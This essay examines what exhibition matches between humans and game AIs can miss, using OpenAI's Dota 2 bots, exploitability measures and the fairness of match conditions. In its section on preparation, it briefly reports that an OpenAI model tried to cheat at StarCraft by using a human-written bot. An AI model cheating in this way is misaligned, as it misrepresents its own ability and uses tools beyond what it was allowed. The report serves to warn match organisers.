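# Exhibition matches between humans and game AIs: what they can miss and how much a fair test must cover

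## What an exhibition match shows and what it can miss

An exhibition match between humans and an AI is a short, publicised contest that the AI's developers stage against selected players to demonstrate its strength. In the best-known early case, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Programs have since won such matches at Go, poker and several video games. Sheep Esports (2025) reported Elon Musk's plan for another in 2026, between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and the best human team at the video game League of Legends. The reigning world champions, T1, accepted the challenge.

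An exhibition match produces a score from a few games, against a few people, under conditions that both sides accepted. The public usually draws a broader conclusion, that the machine now plays the game better than people do. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, call such contests milestones, meaning specific problems set in one environment under stated constraints. A benchmark, in their usage, is a set of test cases that ideally covers every type of challenge the program will meet in use. They argue that milestones motivate research but give little interpretable information about a program's strengths and weaknesses. For example, a bot that the AI company OpenAI brought to a video game tournament in August 2017 beat some of the best professionals in the world and then, within the same week, lost to tournament visitors.

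### OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 bot

Valve's game Dota 2 is normally played between two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each base towards the enemy's, along routes lined with defensive towers. Some tournaments also include a one-against-one version, won by the first player to kill the opposing hero twice or destroy a tower. OpenAI built its bot for this version and took it to The International, the Dota 2 championship in Seattle.

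An *agent* is the AI player under test, in one fixed version with fixed settings. OpenAI's agents learned through self-play, improving by playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. The bot started by acting at random and had no human games to imitate. It received rewards for winning and for simpler signs of progress, such as staying healthy, and training shifted its behaviour towards whatever earned more reward. The results below come from *More on Dota 2* (2017), which OpenAI posted five days after the last match.

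| August 2017 | Opponent | Games (bot first) |
|---|---|---|
| 7th | Blitz, a former professional | 3–0 |
| 7th | Pajkatt | 2–1 |
| 7th | CC&C | 3–0 |
| 9th | Arteezy | 10–0 |
| 10th | Sumail | 6–0 |
| 10th | Sumail, playing the previous day's bot | 1–2 |
| 11th | Dendi, on the main stage | 2–0 |

The human players were very strong. Arteezy had a matchmaking rating of about 10,000, on a scale where 99.99% of players are below 7,500, and OpenAI regarded Sumail as the best one-against-one player in the world. Excluding Sumail's three games against the older bot, the humans won one game in twenty-seven. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017), the announcement published on the day of the Dendi match, described the bot as undefeated over the week against many top professionals. That is true of whole matches against the newest version, but not of single games or of the version that was one day old when Sumail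 beat it. The most-watched match also provides less evidence than it seems to, because Dendi lost the first game badly, forfeited the second and refused a third, according to GeekWire (2017).

On stage, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, attributed the win to how much the bot had practised. Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players* quotes him telling the host that the bot had "played far more into the strategy space than any human has". The bot had almost certainly played more than any human, but playing many games doesn't guarantee meeting a wide range of situations. Dota 2 has an enormous state space, the set of all situations that can arise in a game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts the full five-a-side game at roughly 20,000 decisions, with between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from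 at an average moment, compared with about 35 in chess. The one-against-one game is smaller, but no training run comes near to visiting all of its state space. Self-play covers the situations that the agent and its copies steer towards. If none of the copies ever tries a certain trick, more games won't teach the agent how to answer it.

### A thousand games by any means

After the Dendi match, OpenAI put the bot on about fifty computers at the tournament and invited visitors to beat it however they could. They played more than 1,000 games. Valve offered winners fifty sets of a decorative outfit for Shadow Fiend, the hero both sides used, and htxt (2017) reported that they had claimed all fifty by the end of the night. OpenAI published no count of human wins, so the bot's overall score against the visitors is unknown, but it sorted the successful methods into three kinds.

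One was creep pulling. Each side's creeps appear at intervals near its base and walk towards the middle of the map. Challengers slipped behind the bot's outer towers and got its new creeps to chase them. After several rounds of this, a challenger had dozens of creeps following them around the map. With the bot's creeps away from the front, the challenger's creeps could wear down the bot's tower, and destroying a tower ends the game.

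Other challengers bought two items, orb of venom and wind lace, which together give a hero a large speed advantage at the very start. They could chase down the bot and kill it early, then use their lead to get the second kill needed to win. The last method used Shadow Fiend's raze attack. Several strong players killed the bot in the opening minutes by landing three to five razes in a short span, which OpenAI noted takes a lot of skill.

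A blind spot is a kind of situation in which an otherwise strong agent plays badly. An exploit is a repeatable way of steering the agent into a blind spot and winning. Creep pulling fits both definitions, since two players both trying to play well would hardly ever produce that line of creeps. The raze attack fits less well because it looks more like a fight that a very good player could win against a very good opponent. Strange play alone was not enough to beat the bot. SirActionSlacks, a popular figure in the Dota community, tried to distract it by rushing it with couriers, the units that normally carry items, and lost.

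There had already been one warning that week. On the Monday, Pajkatt took a game off the bot by buying a magic wand unusually early. The wand stores charges during a fight, which its owner can spend to recover health. Pajkatt baited the bot into attacking, healed himself and won. Brockman and his colleague Szymon Sidor explained in a Y Combinator interview, *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), that OpenAI had listed the item purchases its bots could make in training, and an early wand was not on the list. The bot was very good at calculating who would win a fight, but it had only trained against copies of itself, none of which ever carried that many charges.

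OpenAI added the purchase to the list and resumed training. By Thursday Sumail noticed that the bot was casting its razes from outside his field of view. Attacks from out of sight add no charge to an opponent's wand, a rule that OpenAI's developers had not known. So self-play could teach the bot even the details of the wand once a person had pointed out the gap. Human players had also exposed weaknesses in earlier versions before the developers fixed them. OpenAI (2018) recalled that its first agent, in March 2017, beat other bots but became confused against humans, until the team began to vary the health, speed and starting level of the units at random during training. When a test player later found a way to win consistently, the team added more randomness and the method stopped working.

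The bot that visitors exploited at the public event may not have been the version that beat Dendi. Alex Irpan, who blogs about machine learning and reinforcement learning, wrote in 2019 that it was an older one. If so, the exploits don't strictly prove that the main-stage version could be beaten the same way, and that version may have had fewer weaknesses. But days after the Dendi match, OpenAI wrote that the bot "can still be confused" in situations very different from those in its training, and described fixing this as work still to do. Two years later, OpenAI (2019) said it had known the one-against-one bot would be open to clever strategies. The newest version probably shared at least some of the older one's weaknesses, though only trying the same tricks against it could have settled the question.

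### Why the professionals did not find them

The simplest reason is that there were so few games. If there is a one-in-fifty chance that somebody tries creep pulling in any one game, thirty games will pass without it slightly more often than not. Even that understates the chance of missing it, because a player who does not think of the trick in the first game may well not think of it in the tenth. If each of six players had a one-in-fifty chance of having the idea at all, all six would miss it almost nine times in ten. When OpenAI was about to open a later Dota bot to the public, Irpan likewise expected the number of challengers to matter more than their skill.

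A professional's skill may even make an agent's weaknesses harder to find. Organisers pick opponents for their strength at the normal game, and professionals become strong by dropping habits that lose to other professionals. Self-play removes an agent's bad habits in much the same way, so the two tend to play in situations that both know well. Professionals may also have different motives from people trying to win a prize. Sidor thought they had little interest in counterintuitive ways to beat the bot and mostly wanted a practice partner that would improve their play. The three players who faced the bot on the first day agreed that Sumail would figure it out. Sumail lost six games and called it unbeatable, but a day later visitors were beating it and winning prizes.

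An exhibition match also gives the human little time to learn. Dendi had only one complete game, played in front of an arena crowd. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI* reported that players who had seen the bot in action and learned its tactics could then beat it fairly handily. However, players can also improve without finding an exploit. Brockman and Sidor mentioned a professional who worked up to winning 20 or 30% of games after playing hundreds, and Sidor explained that this player had become about as good as the bot at the bot's own style. A rising human score therefore does not by itself reveal a blind spot, and somebody has to examine how the human won.

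More recent matches have given the human more games and more time to prepare. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, tested their program Obscuro at Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move. The top-ranked human played twenty games over two days, with a night to analyse the first ten, and Obscuro won 16–4. It also won 97 of 100 completed games against players of varying skill, and all of 1,000 games against an opponent that moved at random. This is much better evidence than a single evening on stage. The random opponent is useful because it leads the program into odd positions that no expert would enter. But random play does not target the positions where the program is weakest, and one expert with one night to prepare may not find those either.

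The Dota players also faced different versions of the bot, because OpenAI retrained it through the week. The version that played Dendi on Friday won 60% of its games against Thursday's. By Wednesday afternoon, hours before Arteezy was due to play, the newest version had started taking needless damage in the opening, apparently as bait. The team therefore had Monday's bot play the first wave of creeps and the new one take over afterwards. Brockman recalled that this combination beat Arteezy three times before the team swapped in a further-trained version for the remaining games, so the 10–0 score combines results from at least two agents.

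Updating the agent between matches is sensible for a research team in a hurry, but it complicates the test because a weakness that a player finds on Monday may be gone by Wednesday. The alternative is a frozen agent, which does not learn between games, though its opponents can. Players who find a weakness in a frozen agent can exploit it repeatedly, refine their approach and tell the next player.

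### Situations, conditions and opponents

A final score doesn't show which situations came up in the games. That same week, OpenAI's team noticed that the bot's input data did not show when an opponent was teleporting away, which any human can see on the screen. A match would not reveal this gap if nobody teleported at an important moment. Straight after the Dendi match, Irpan's *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* offered a rule of thumb for demonstrations, which is to assume that anything the developers have not shown or mentioned does not yet work. The rule is severe, but it would have served a reader well in August 2017. OpenAI pointed out that in the five-a-side game such oddities would be part of normal play rather than exploits, and an agent would have to cope with them.

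Several conditions of Dendi's match against the OpenAI bot may have shaped the result. Fortune (2017) noted that one-against-one play removes much of the complexity of the normal game. Both sides had to use Shadow Fiend, whose attacks reward exact timing and distance, and the bot received positions and distances as numbers while Dendi had to judge them by eye. OpenAI later gave the bot's reaction time as 67 milliseconds, faster than a human's. But the bot issued about as many commands per minute as an average player, and dozens of professionals trained against it afterwards, which they probably would not have done if its only strength were its reflexes. The 2–0 result does not show how much of the win came from better decisions and how much from better reflexes. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan and Togelius (2019) conclude that there is no completely fair way to compare human and AI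 performance at a game, so anyone who stages a match has to choose which advantages to remove and state which ones remain.

An exhibition match also leaves out some kinds of opponent. In the Dota case, these were visitors who had a prize to win and no reputation to protect, and they turned up within hours. After OpenAI's later five-a-side team beat the world champions in 2019, Berner and colleagues wrote that one win in a showmatch "does not prove a broad understanding" of the challenges that human players can present, and they opened that system to the public for four days. Other researchers have since gone beyond human challengers and trained programs solely to beat the strongest Go programs.

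## Stating the claim the match is meant to support

"The AI is better than humans" can mean at least five things, and a match supports some of them much better than others.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| It won these games | Nothing | An error in the record |
| It would usually beat these players under these conditions | The result of a rematch | Losing a longer series to the same players |
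| It beats most players in a stated group | Results against players drawn from that group | Poor results against a fair sample of them |
| No opponent can beat it reliably | Results against anybody, including people who have studied it | One opponent who keeps winning |
| It understands the game broadly | Play in odd positions or under altered rules | Failures that a person with a good grasp of the game would avoid |

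OpenAI's description of its 2017 bot as undefeated was a claim of the first kind, but many people took it as one of the last two. An organiser can prevent this misunderstanding by writing the claim down before the match. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends something similar for AI systems in general, which it calls a validity case. Whoever makes a claim defines exactly what it is about, shows that the measurements support it, and states the assumptions that rule out other explanations. Where feasible, they also decide before testing starts what evidence would be enough. For a Dota match, a claim narrow enough to turn out false might be that one named version of the bot, with fixed settings, would win more than half of its one-against-one games against the hundred highest-rated players.

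*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses three terms from Salaudeen and colleagues to describe how well a test supports a claim. A test has construct validity if it measures the intended property, which for a match might be good decisions rather than fast reflexes. It has content validity if it covers all the relevant parts of that property, and external validity if the result carries over to other settings. A match can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

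### Expected score, population average and worst case

Each of the three middle claims in the table can be expressed as a number. Let *a* stand for the agent and *b* for an opponent, each treated as a complete way of playing, including any random choices. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The expected score *S*(*a*, *b*) is the average that *a* would score per game in an endless series against *b* under the agreed conditions. In a game without draws, it is the agent's chance of winning.

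Many games favour one side, as chess favours White, so the players should swap sides and *S* should average over both. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) defines one player as outperforming another if it has the higher expected payoff in a contest of such paired games, however many pairs they play. On the scale used here, *a* outperforms *b* when *S*(*a*, *b*) is above ½.

A claim about a group also needs a statement of who is in the group and how likely each member is to turn up. Let *D*(*b*) be the probability that the next opponent is *b*. The population average is then

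*A*(*a*, *D*) = the sum, over every opponent *b*, of *D*(*b*) × *S*(*a*, *b*).

The average depends on *D* as well as on the agent, so "it wins 95% of games against humans" means little unless we know which humans. The average also differs from the share of players the agent outperforms. An agent that wins 55% of its games against every player outperforms all of them, but its population average is only 55%.

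The claim that no opponent can beat the agent reliably concerns its worst case:

*W*(*a*) = the minimum, over every possible opponent *b*, of *S*(*a*, *b*).

The opponent that produces this minimum is a best response to *a*, meaning the strategy that scores highest against that fixed agent. "Every possible opponent" includes strategies that nobody has ever played. A best response may do terribly against anyone else.

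Whether a given worst case is bad depends on what perfect play could have secured. The game value *V* is the highest worst case that any strategy can achieve. When the players swap sides equally, *V* is ½, because two perfect players would have equal chances. Exploitability is the shortfall,

*E*(*a*) = *V* − *W*(*a*),

which follows the definition that Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give for a single player. With sides swapped, it runs from 0, for a player that nobody can beat on average, to ½, for one that some opponent beats every time.

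An AI's worst-case expected score is never higher than its expected score against any particular opponent. Beating another professional therefore leaves open whether someone else could do better against it, but a single opponent who wins reliably shows that its worst case is poor. Calculating exploitability exactly requires going through the whole game, which is impossible for a game as large as Go, so researchers estimate it by searching for strategies that score well against the AI.

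### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose one player picks rock, paper or scissors at random, each a third of the time, and another always plays rock. The random player is equally likely to win, tie or lose each throw. If a win counts as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0, both players have an expected score of ½. A match of any length therefore gives no reason to prefer either player.

The random player's expected score is ½ against any opponent, because a win, a draw and a loss are equally likely whatever the opponent throws. Its worst case is therefore ½ and its exploitability is 0. The best response to the other player is to throw paper every time, which always wins, so that player's worst case is 0 and its exploitability is ½, the highest possible.

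Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) use almost the same example in *DeepStack*, a paper about a poker program of that name, to explain why head-to-head results are a poor guide to exploitability. They also describe two real poker programs, Act1 and Slumbot, which had finished second and third in an annual competition for such programs. The two were statistically indistinguishable when they played each other, with a gap within 20 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand). But a method that looked for good replies to each program's play could win at least 3,302 thousandths per hand from Act1 and 4,020 from Slumbot. A player who folds every hand loses only 750. The figures for Act1 and Slumbot are minimums, so they do not show exactly how far apart the two programs are, but both were far easier to beat than their competition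 results suggested.

A program can be exploited even if it is only partly predictable. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) had language models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knew the probability of each of their moves. If a model had a 90% chance of playing rock, for example, the opponent would play paper, and the model would score only 0.1 even if it played scissors the rest of the time. Aligned models, which have had extra training to make them follow instructions and suit users, did worse than the base models they came from, and the study links this to their more predictable moves.

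A player can have low exploitability without being good at winning. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) compared players against 43 programs from two old tournaments, some of them deliberately weak. Each match had 1,000 throws, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss.

| Player | Average result against the 43 programs | Average loss to its worst opponent among them |
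|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 9 |
| Greenberg, winner of the second tournament | +288 | 4 |

In theory, the random player's figure would be zero rather than 9. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the estimates and to computers generating random numbers by a fixed procedure. Greenberg predicts an opponent's next move from the moves so far, so it can win points from weak programs that the random player can only tie with. Lanctot and colleagues argue that a good agent should have both a high average and low exploitability, and a match organiser has similar reasons to report both.

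The right-hand column covers only 43 opponents, so it can make a player look safer than it is. When the researchers trained new programs to beat each of the 43 in turn, the average loss rose from 316 to 420 points. Greenberg's 4 is its worst result against those 43 opponents, and some other program might do better against it.

### When only a few opponents know the exploit

Now take an agent that plays a more complex game with no draws. Ordinary professionals make up 99.9% of its possible opponents, and it beats them 95% of the time. The other 0.1% know an exploit, and it beats them 5% of the time. Its population average is

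0.999 × 0.95 + 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.9491, or about 94.9%.

A long match against an ordinary professional would suggest that the agent's win rate is 95%. No match of practical length could distinguish that from the population average of 94.9%, and even a perfect measurement of the average would not reveal the weakness. The agent's worst-case win rate is 5%, assuming that no other opponent does even better against it, so its exploitability is 0.45.

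The population average can also change quickly. If a share *p* of the opponents know the exploit, the average is 0.95 − 0.90*p*. It drops to 86% when one opponent in ten knows the exploit, and to 50% when half do. A popular video explaining the exploit could cause such a drop without any change to the agent, whose worst case is 5% throughout.

Two agents can also have the same score against ordinary professionals for different reasons. One might lose one game in twenty through small errors scattered across all kinds of positions. The other might play almost perfectly apart from a single blind spot, which comes up in one ordinary game in twenty and always makes it lose. An opponent who knows how to exploit that blind spot can beat the second agent nearly every time but has no similar method against the first.

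OpenAI opened its five-a-side Dota system to the public in 2019. It won 99.4% of its competitive games, but Canaan and Togelius note that one team beat it ten times in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, ten straight wins would essentially never happen. That team must have had a much better chance than 0.6%, whether through an exploit or unusually good play.

Judging an agent by its worst case can also be too harsh. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both score zero in the worst case, so they are equally exploitable, although the first is plainly the better player. The researchers suggest also looking at how much training an opponent needs before it can exploit the agent. Human champions would do badly in a worst-case test too, since some chess programs beat all of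 them. An AI could lose to some perfect counter-strategy and still be harder to beat than any person.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, use more practical versions of the claim. They call a Go program "human robust" if no opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not. They also ask how much computation it takes to train an opponent that beats the program. The organiser of a human match could limit the claim in a similar way, for example by saying that no professional with a copy of the agent and a month to study it will win more than a quarter of their games. This claim is much stronger than one about the average, and still testable.

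A Go program can be much weaker in the worst case than on average. The leading Go programs were far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a strategy for beating them. Another program learned the strategy, and human experts could copy it to win consistently.

### From winning to understanding

The claim that an agent understands a game broadly cannot be captured in a formula, but *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a useful definition of capability by Harding and Sharadin. Under their definition, a system has a capability if, in appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries", and its success is no coincidence. Memorised answers, for instance, would not count. For a game, one still has to say which situations the agent should succeed in. A broad claim would include positions that good players rarely reach,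 and perhaps small changes to the rules.

People often get from a victory to this claim by way of an argument like the following:

1. The agent beat very strong human players.
2. It did so by playing well, and the match conditions did not hand it the win.
3. Playing that well takes a broad understanding of the game.
4. A player with a broad understanding also copes with unfamiliar situations.

The match is meant to support the claim that the agent will cope with unfamiliar situations. The weak step in the argument is the assumption that playing well takes broad understanding. The match does establish that the agent won, and careful organisers can do a lot to show that it won by playing well. Broad understanding would also help with unfamiliar situations, since that is most of what the term means.

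Among humans, that assumption is usually reasonable. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that no one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must have used general abilities to learn it. People also learn from far fewer games than a self-play system does and have to rely on ideas that carry over from one position to another. In an everyday example from the roboticist Brooks (2017), we would trust someone who can drive a manual car to drive an automatic.

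He objects that people apply the same habit to machines. Canaan and Togelius report his view that humans are prone to infer competence from performance. They add that we might expect the world's best Go player to be able to play on a board of a different size, lose on purpose, or play passable chess, and that most game-playing programs of the time could do none of these. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) likewise says that we expect a machine that excels in one domain to do well in another "because that is what a human would do".

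The inference is weaker for an AI because it can become good at a game in other ways. Chollet argues that developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge or adding training data, without making the system any better at handling new problems. In his extreme example, a program stores a huge number of situations with a good action for each, then plays by looking up the stored situation most like the current one. With enough examples, spaced closely enough, it could play any video game well. OpenAI's five-a-side Dota system learned from 45,000 years of play.

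No program can store every situation in Go or Dota 2, so an agent that beats professionals in positions it has never seen must be generalising to some extent. Chollet replies that such systems generalise locally, to situations close to those in their training. Games against professionals mostly stay within those situations, so they are weak evidence about anything beyond them.

Brooks (2015) went further in an earlier essay, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, writing that chess programs play better than humans but have nowhere near human-level competence at chess, partly because they cannot explain why a move is good or teach anyone except by serving as a practice partner. Requiring explanations or teaching seems too strict a test for a match, since an agent could handle every position without being able to explain any of its moves. It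 would also be a poor test of a language model, which might explain a move well and still play badly.

It is also a mistake to conclude from a loss that a machine has no real skill. In cognitive science, competence means the underlying capacity to do a task, and performance means what somebody does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) shows how the two can differ with the examples of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns against dismissing a machine's ability because it does not look like a human's. The Dota bot that fell for creep pulling was still excellent at judging fights. Its losses refuted the claim that nobody could beat it reliably and were evidence against a broad understanding of the game, but they did not show that its skill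 in ordinary play was not real.

Changing the rules or starting positions can test a claim of broad understanding more directly than adding professional opponents. Brooks argues that a good human player can adapt to a small change in the rules, but that Deep Blue could not, and neither could AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An organiser could announce such a change shortly before a game, or start some games from strange positions, and see whether the agent's play suffers more than the human's.

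## Making the conditions comparable

An organiser who has written down a claim can work out which advantages would undermine it. Superhuman reflexes undermine the claim that a bot makes better decisions than professionals, because they could win the match on their own, but they don't undermine the claim that the bot can win. Canaan and Togelius describe the usual view in sport, which is that a contest is unfair when something that should not affect the game substantially favours one side. Weightlifting can fairly favour strong people, but a chess match would be unfair if it gave extra pieces to whoever could lift more.

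They list seven kinds of difference between humans and machines that people tend to complain about. Each raises a question that an organiser can answer before the match, and the organiser can usually reduce the difference or at least record it.

| Dimension | What to ask | One way to equalise or record it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Do both sides get the same information in the same form? | Let the agent see only the screen, or publish a list of the data it receives |
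| Output | Can both sides act equally fast, often and precisely? | Delay the agent's actions to match a measured human reaction time, and log them |
| Experience | How much has each side played, both in general and against this opponent? | Give the human practice games against the frozen agent |
| Knowledge | What has each side received from other people, such as opening tables or records of the opponent's games? | Exchange game records, and list every file and tool the agent can use |
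| Compute | What hardware, energy and money does the agent need? | Fix the hardware and thinking time, and publish the cost |
| Psychology | Will fear, tiredness or the crowd affect one side more? | Schedule breaks, and play some games in private |
| Common sense | What does each side know about the world that helps in this game? | Add games with changed graphics, so that familiar objects give no hints |

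Human sport mostly regulates input and output, through rules such as weight classes and bans on performance-altering substances, and treats nearly everything else as skill. We praise a person who knows more openings or copes better with stress, but the same advantage can seem unfair in a machine. Input and output are usually the first thing people argue about in video games, but they hardly matter in board games. AlphaGo needed a person to enter the position and place its stones, and a robotic arm would not have made it a better Go player.

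### What OpenAI Five could see and do

OpenAI Five, the five-a-side Dota 2 system that beat the world champions in 2019, read its information directly from the game. It always had the health and attack value of every unit in sight, while a human has to click on units one at a time to get the same numbers. It also acted without a mouse or keyboard, choosing an ability, a target, an offset from that target and a delay of one to four frames, while a human has to press the right keys and place a cursor by hand. Canaan and Togelius quote a Motherboard article that called these advantages "basically cheating" and noted that tournaments have disqualified players for using mice programmed with illegal shortcuts.

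OpenAI slowed OpenAI Five's average reaction time from 80 milliseconds in 2018 to 217 by 2019, close to the typical human's 250 or so. Matching the human average removes only part of the advantage, because a figure like 250 milliseconds describes somebody who is watching for a signal and ready to respond. In the middle of a team fight, a player takes longer, since they must first be looking at the right part of the screen and then choose among several responses. OpenAI Five didn't have to look around, because it received data on every visible unit at once. The AI researcher Mike Cook watched the 2018 matches, when the delay was 200 milliseconds, and still saw the system interrupt spells and combine powerful abilities in ways that seemed impossible for people.

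A stricter rule would make the agent play from the screen. Even then, it would probably judge distances better than a person could, for example when deciding whether a target is just within range of a spell. In 2019 Canaan and Togelius also worried that insisting on screen images would hold up game-playing research until someone had essentially solved computer vision. That objection is much weaker now. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, reported that an agent called Lumine 2 had completed the main story of a large modern game using only screen pixels, a keyboard and a mouse. The agent took 23.7 hours, compared with about 27.3 for an average player.

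Not every recent agent works this way. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra playing the game from the server's network traffic and database files. The agent cleared the starting zone for one of the game's races in 40 minutes without dying. Neither run was a match against professionals, but together they show why an organiser has to ask what an agent sees rather than assume it sees a screen.

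### Equal reaction times in Blade & Soul

Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for duels in Blade & Soul, an online role-playing game. Two fighters have three minutes to reduce each other's health to zero. To make reaction times roughly equal, the researchers delayed the agents' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, the average reaction time of the game's professionals. The agents used only information a human could get during a fight, although they received it as numbers. Because some character classes have an advantage over others, both sides played the same class with the same skills.

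The team trained three agents with different styles by changing their rewards. The aggressive agent lost points for every moment a fight lasted and for staying away from its opponent. The defensive agent had neither penalty, and its rewards gave more weight to protecting its own health. The balanced agent had smaller penalties than the aggressive one. Two past world champions tested all three, and the agents then faced three other professionals at the 2018 world championship.

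| Agent | Against the two past champions | At the championship | Total (agent first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 9–1 | 2–0 | 11–1 |
| Balanced | 4–5 | 1–2 | 5–7 |
| Defensive | 5–3 | 0–2 | 5–5 |

All three agents had the same delay, so reaction time cannot explain why one dominated while the other two roughly broke even. Interviews with the past champions suggested that stamina was part of the reason. Human players often need a break between exchanges, but the aggressive agent kept attacking.

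The agents' results against another machine fit this explanation. Each played 1,000 games against an agent trained by ordinary self-play. The aggressive agent won 59.5%, slightly less than the balanced agent's 63.8% and the defensive agent's 63.2%, yet it did far better than either of them against people. The exact size of that gap is uncertain, because the human results rest on only 34 games and the past champions chose how many to play against each style.

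The study's headline win rate of 62% against professionals combines the results of all three agents. An organiser could have reported a decisive win by entering only the aggressive agent, or a narrow loss by entering only the balanced one. The choice of agent is therefore one of the conditions to record. Whether relentless attack should count as skill depends on the claim being tested. It normally would among humans, but a human who fought that way would tire along with the opponent.

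### Preparation and help from others

Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov shows how unequal preparation can be even when both sides have the same information during play. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, and he lost the rematch 3½–2½. IBM's team had adjusted parts of the machine's design for him and worked hardest on the openings it expected him to play. The team could study his whole career because a world champion's games are public. Kasparov argued that IBM should have let him see Deep Blue's earlier games.

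IBM's paper, which Canaan and Togelius quote, reports that none of the preparation specific to Kasparov came up in the match, so openings aimed at him probably did not decide the result. But this does not answer his complaint, which was about his own preparation. A player who has studied an opponent can steer towards positions the opponent handles badly, and Kasparov had little chance to do that.

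Canaan and Togelius suggest that a human might fairly ask to review many of the agent's games, get a summary of the openings and strategies it uses most, and perhaps inspect its source code. If the agent is frozen, this takes little effort. The developers could have it play a thousand games against itself overnight and hand over the records. Practice games would be even more useful, because the human could try something odd and see how the agent responds.

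Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, had a similar advantage over its opponents. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) covers its matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026. None had played Ace before, but Ace had trained on shots from earlier matches against professionals. One player, Shiomi, played a second session three weeks after her first. She won a quarter of her matches in the first session and none in the second, so a little experience did not obviously help her. She may have needed much more, or Ace may have been better.

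Total experience is much harder to equalise. The Blade & Soul agents trained for two weeks, or about four years of play, and OpenAI Five trained for 45,000 years of play. Limiting an agent to the number of games a person can play would usually produce a different and much weaker agent. It makes more sense to publish the amount of training and avoid any claim about how quickly the agent learns.

Agents built on language models raise a newer problem, because they can look for help during the game. Lane (2026), in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had tried to use a StarCraft bot written by a human. If it had succeeded in an exhibition match, the audience would have been watching the bot play instead of the model. Chess tournaments ban phones for much the same reason, and the equivalent for an AI is to cut off its network access and log every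 file and program it opens.

### Computing power, nerves and common sense

No measure of computing power works well for both a brain and a computer. Canaan and Togelius consider comparing energy use, but nobody can tell how much of a human player's energy goes into the game rather than into staying alive. Comparing the number of positions each side examines heavily favours computers. A program that searches ahead does something like trying out moves on spare boards, which no human may do during a tournament game. Cost is easier to measure, and it matters if someone claims that a machine could replace people, since a system that wins but costs many times as much as a human may not be worth using.

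Organisers should list the hardware used to train an agent separately from the hardware it needs to play. Lumine 2's developers trained it on 256 Nvidia H100 graphics cards, but according to Faisal it runs on a single RTX 5090, a card sold for gaming PCs. An agent that wins only with a large amount of hardware supports a narrower claim than one that wins on a laptop. If an agent's strength depends on how long it thinks, organisers can also repeat some games with less time per move.

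Psychological differences usually count against the human. Kasparov talked about fear and the need to rest, and Ke Jie, another champion who lost to AlphaGo, said that psychology was possibly "the weakest part of human beings". The table tennis player Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, lost to Ace in April 2026 and told Sony AI about a less obvious handicap. When she leads against a person, she attacks more to break their spirit. When she is behind, she keeps to her usual game and hopes that they will become flustered. Ace carried on after a mistake as if nothing had happened, so these tactics, which help her against people, were useless.

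An organiser can't make a machine nervous, and adding random errors at tense moments would only make it play worse. But the organiser can at least keep the human from being tired or unsettled for avoidable reasons. In Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the researcher Guilherme Maeda says that warm-up, fatigue and confidence can all noticeably affect a result. That is a good reason to record the schedule, the breaks and how many games each person had already played that day.

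Canaan and Togelius expected humans to have a large advantage only in common sense. A person playing an unfamiliar game can guess that they should collect a coin, attack a spider and stay out of a fire. In 2019, giving that knowledge to a program that played from images was an unsolved problem. Lumine 2 has plenty of it, because it starts from an Alibaba language model and has trained on 134 games. Some agents may even have the advantage now, since a language model could have been trained on more strategy guides than any professional has read. Changing the graphics would help show how much each side relies on familiar objects.

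### How much has to be equal

Canaan and Togelius conclude that a completely fair contest would need an artificial player essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a lifetime of human experience. Adjusting the rules to get closer to this leads to strange results. If the human may use all of the machine's aids, the same algorithm could choose the moves for both sides. If the organiser bans every technique that seems unfair, no program could qualify, because somebody can always describe what a computer does as mere calculation.

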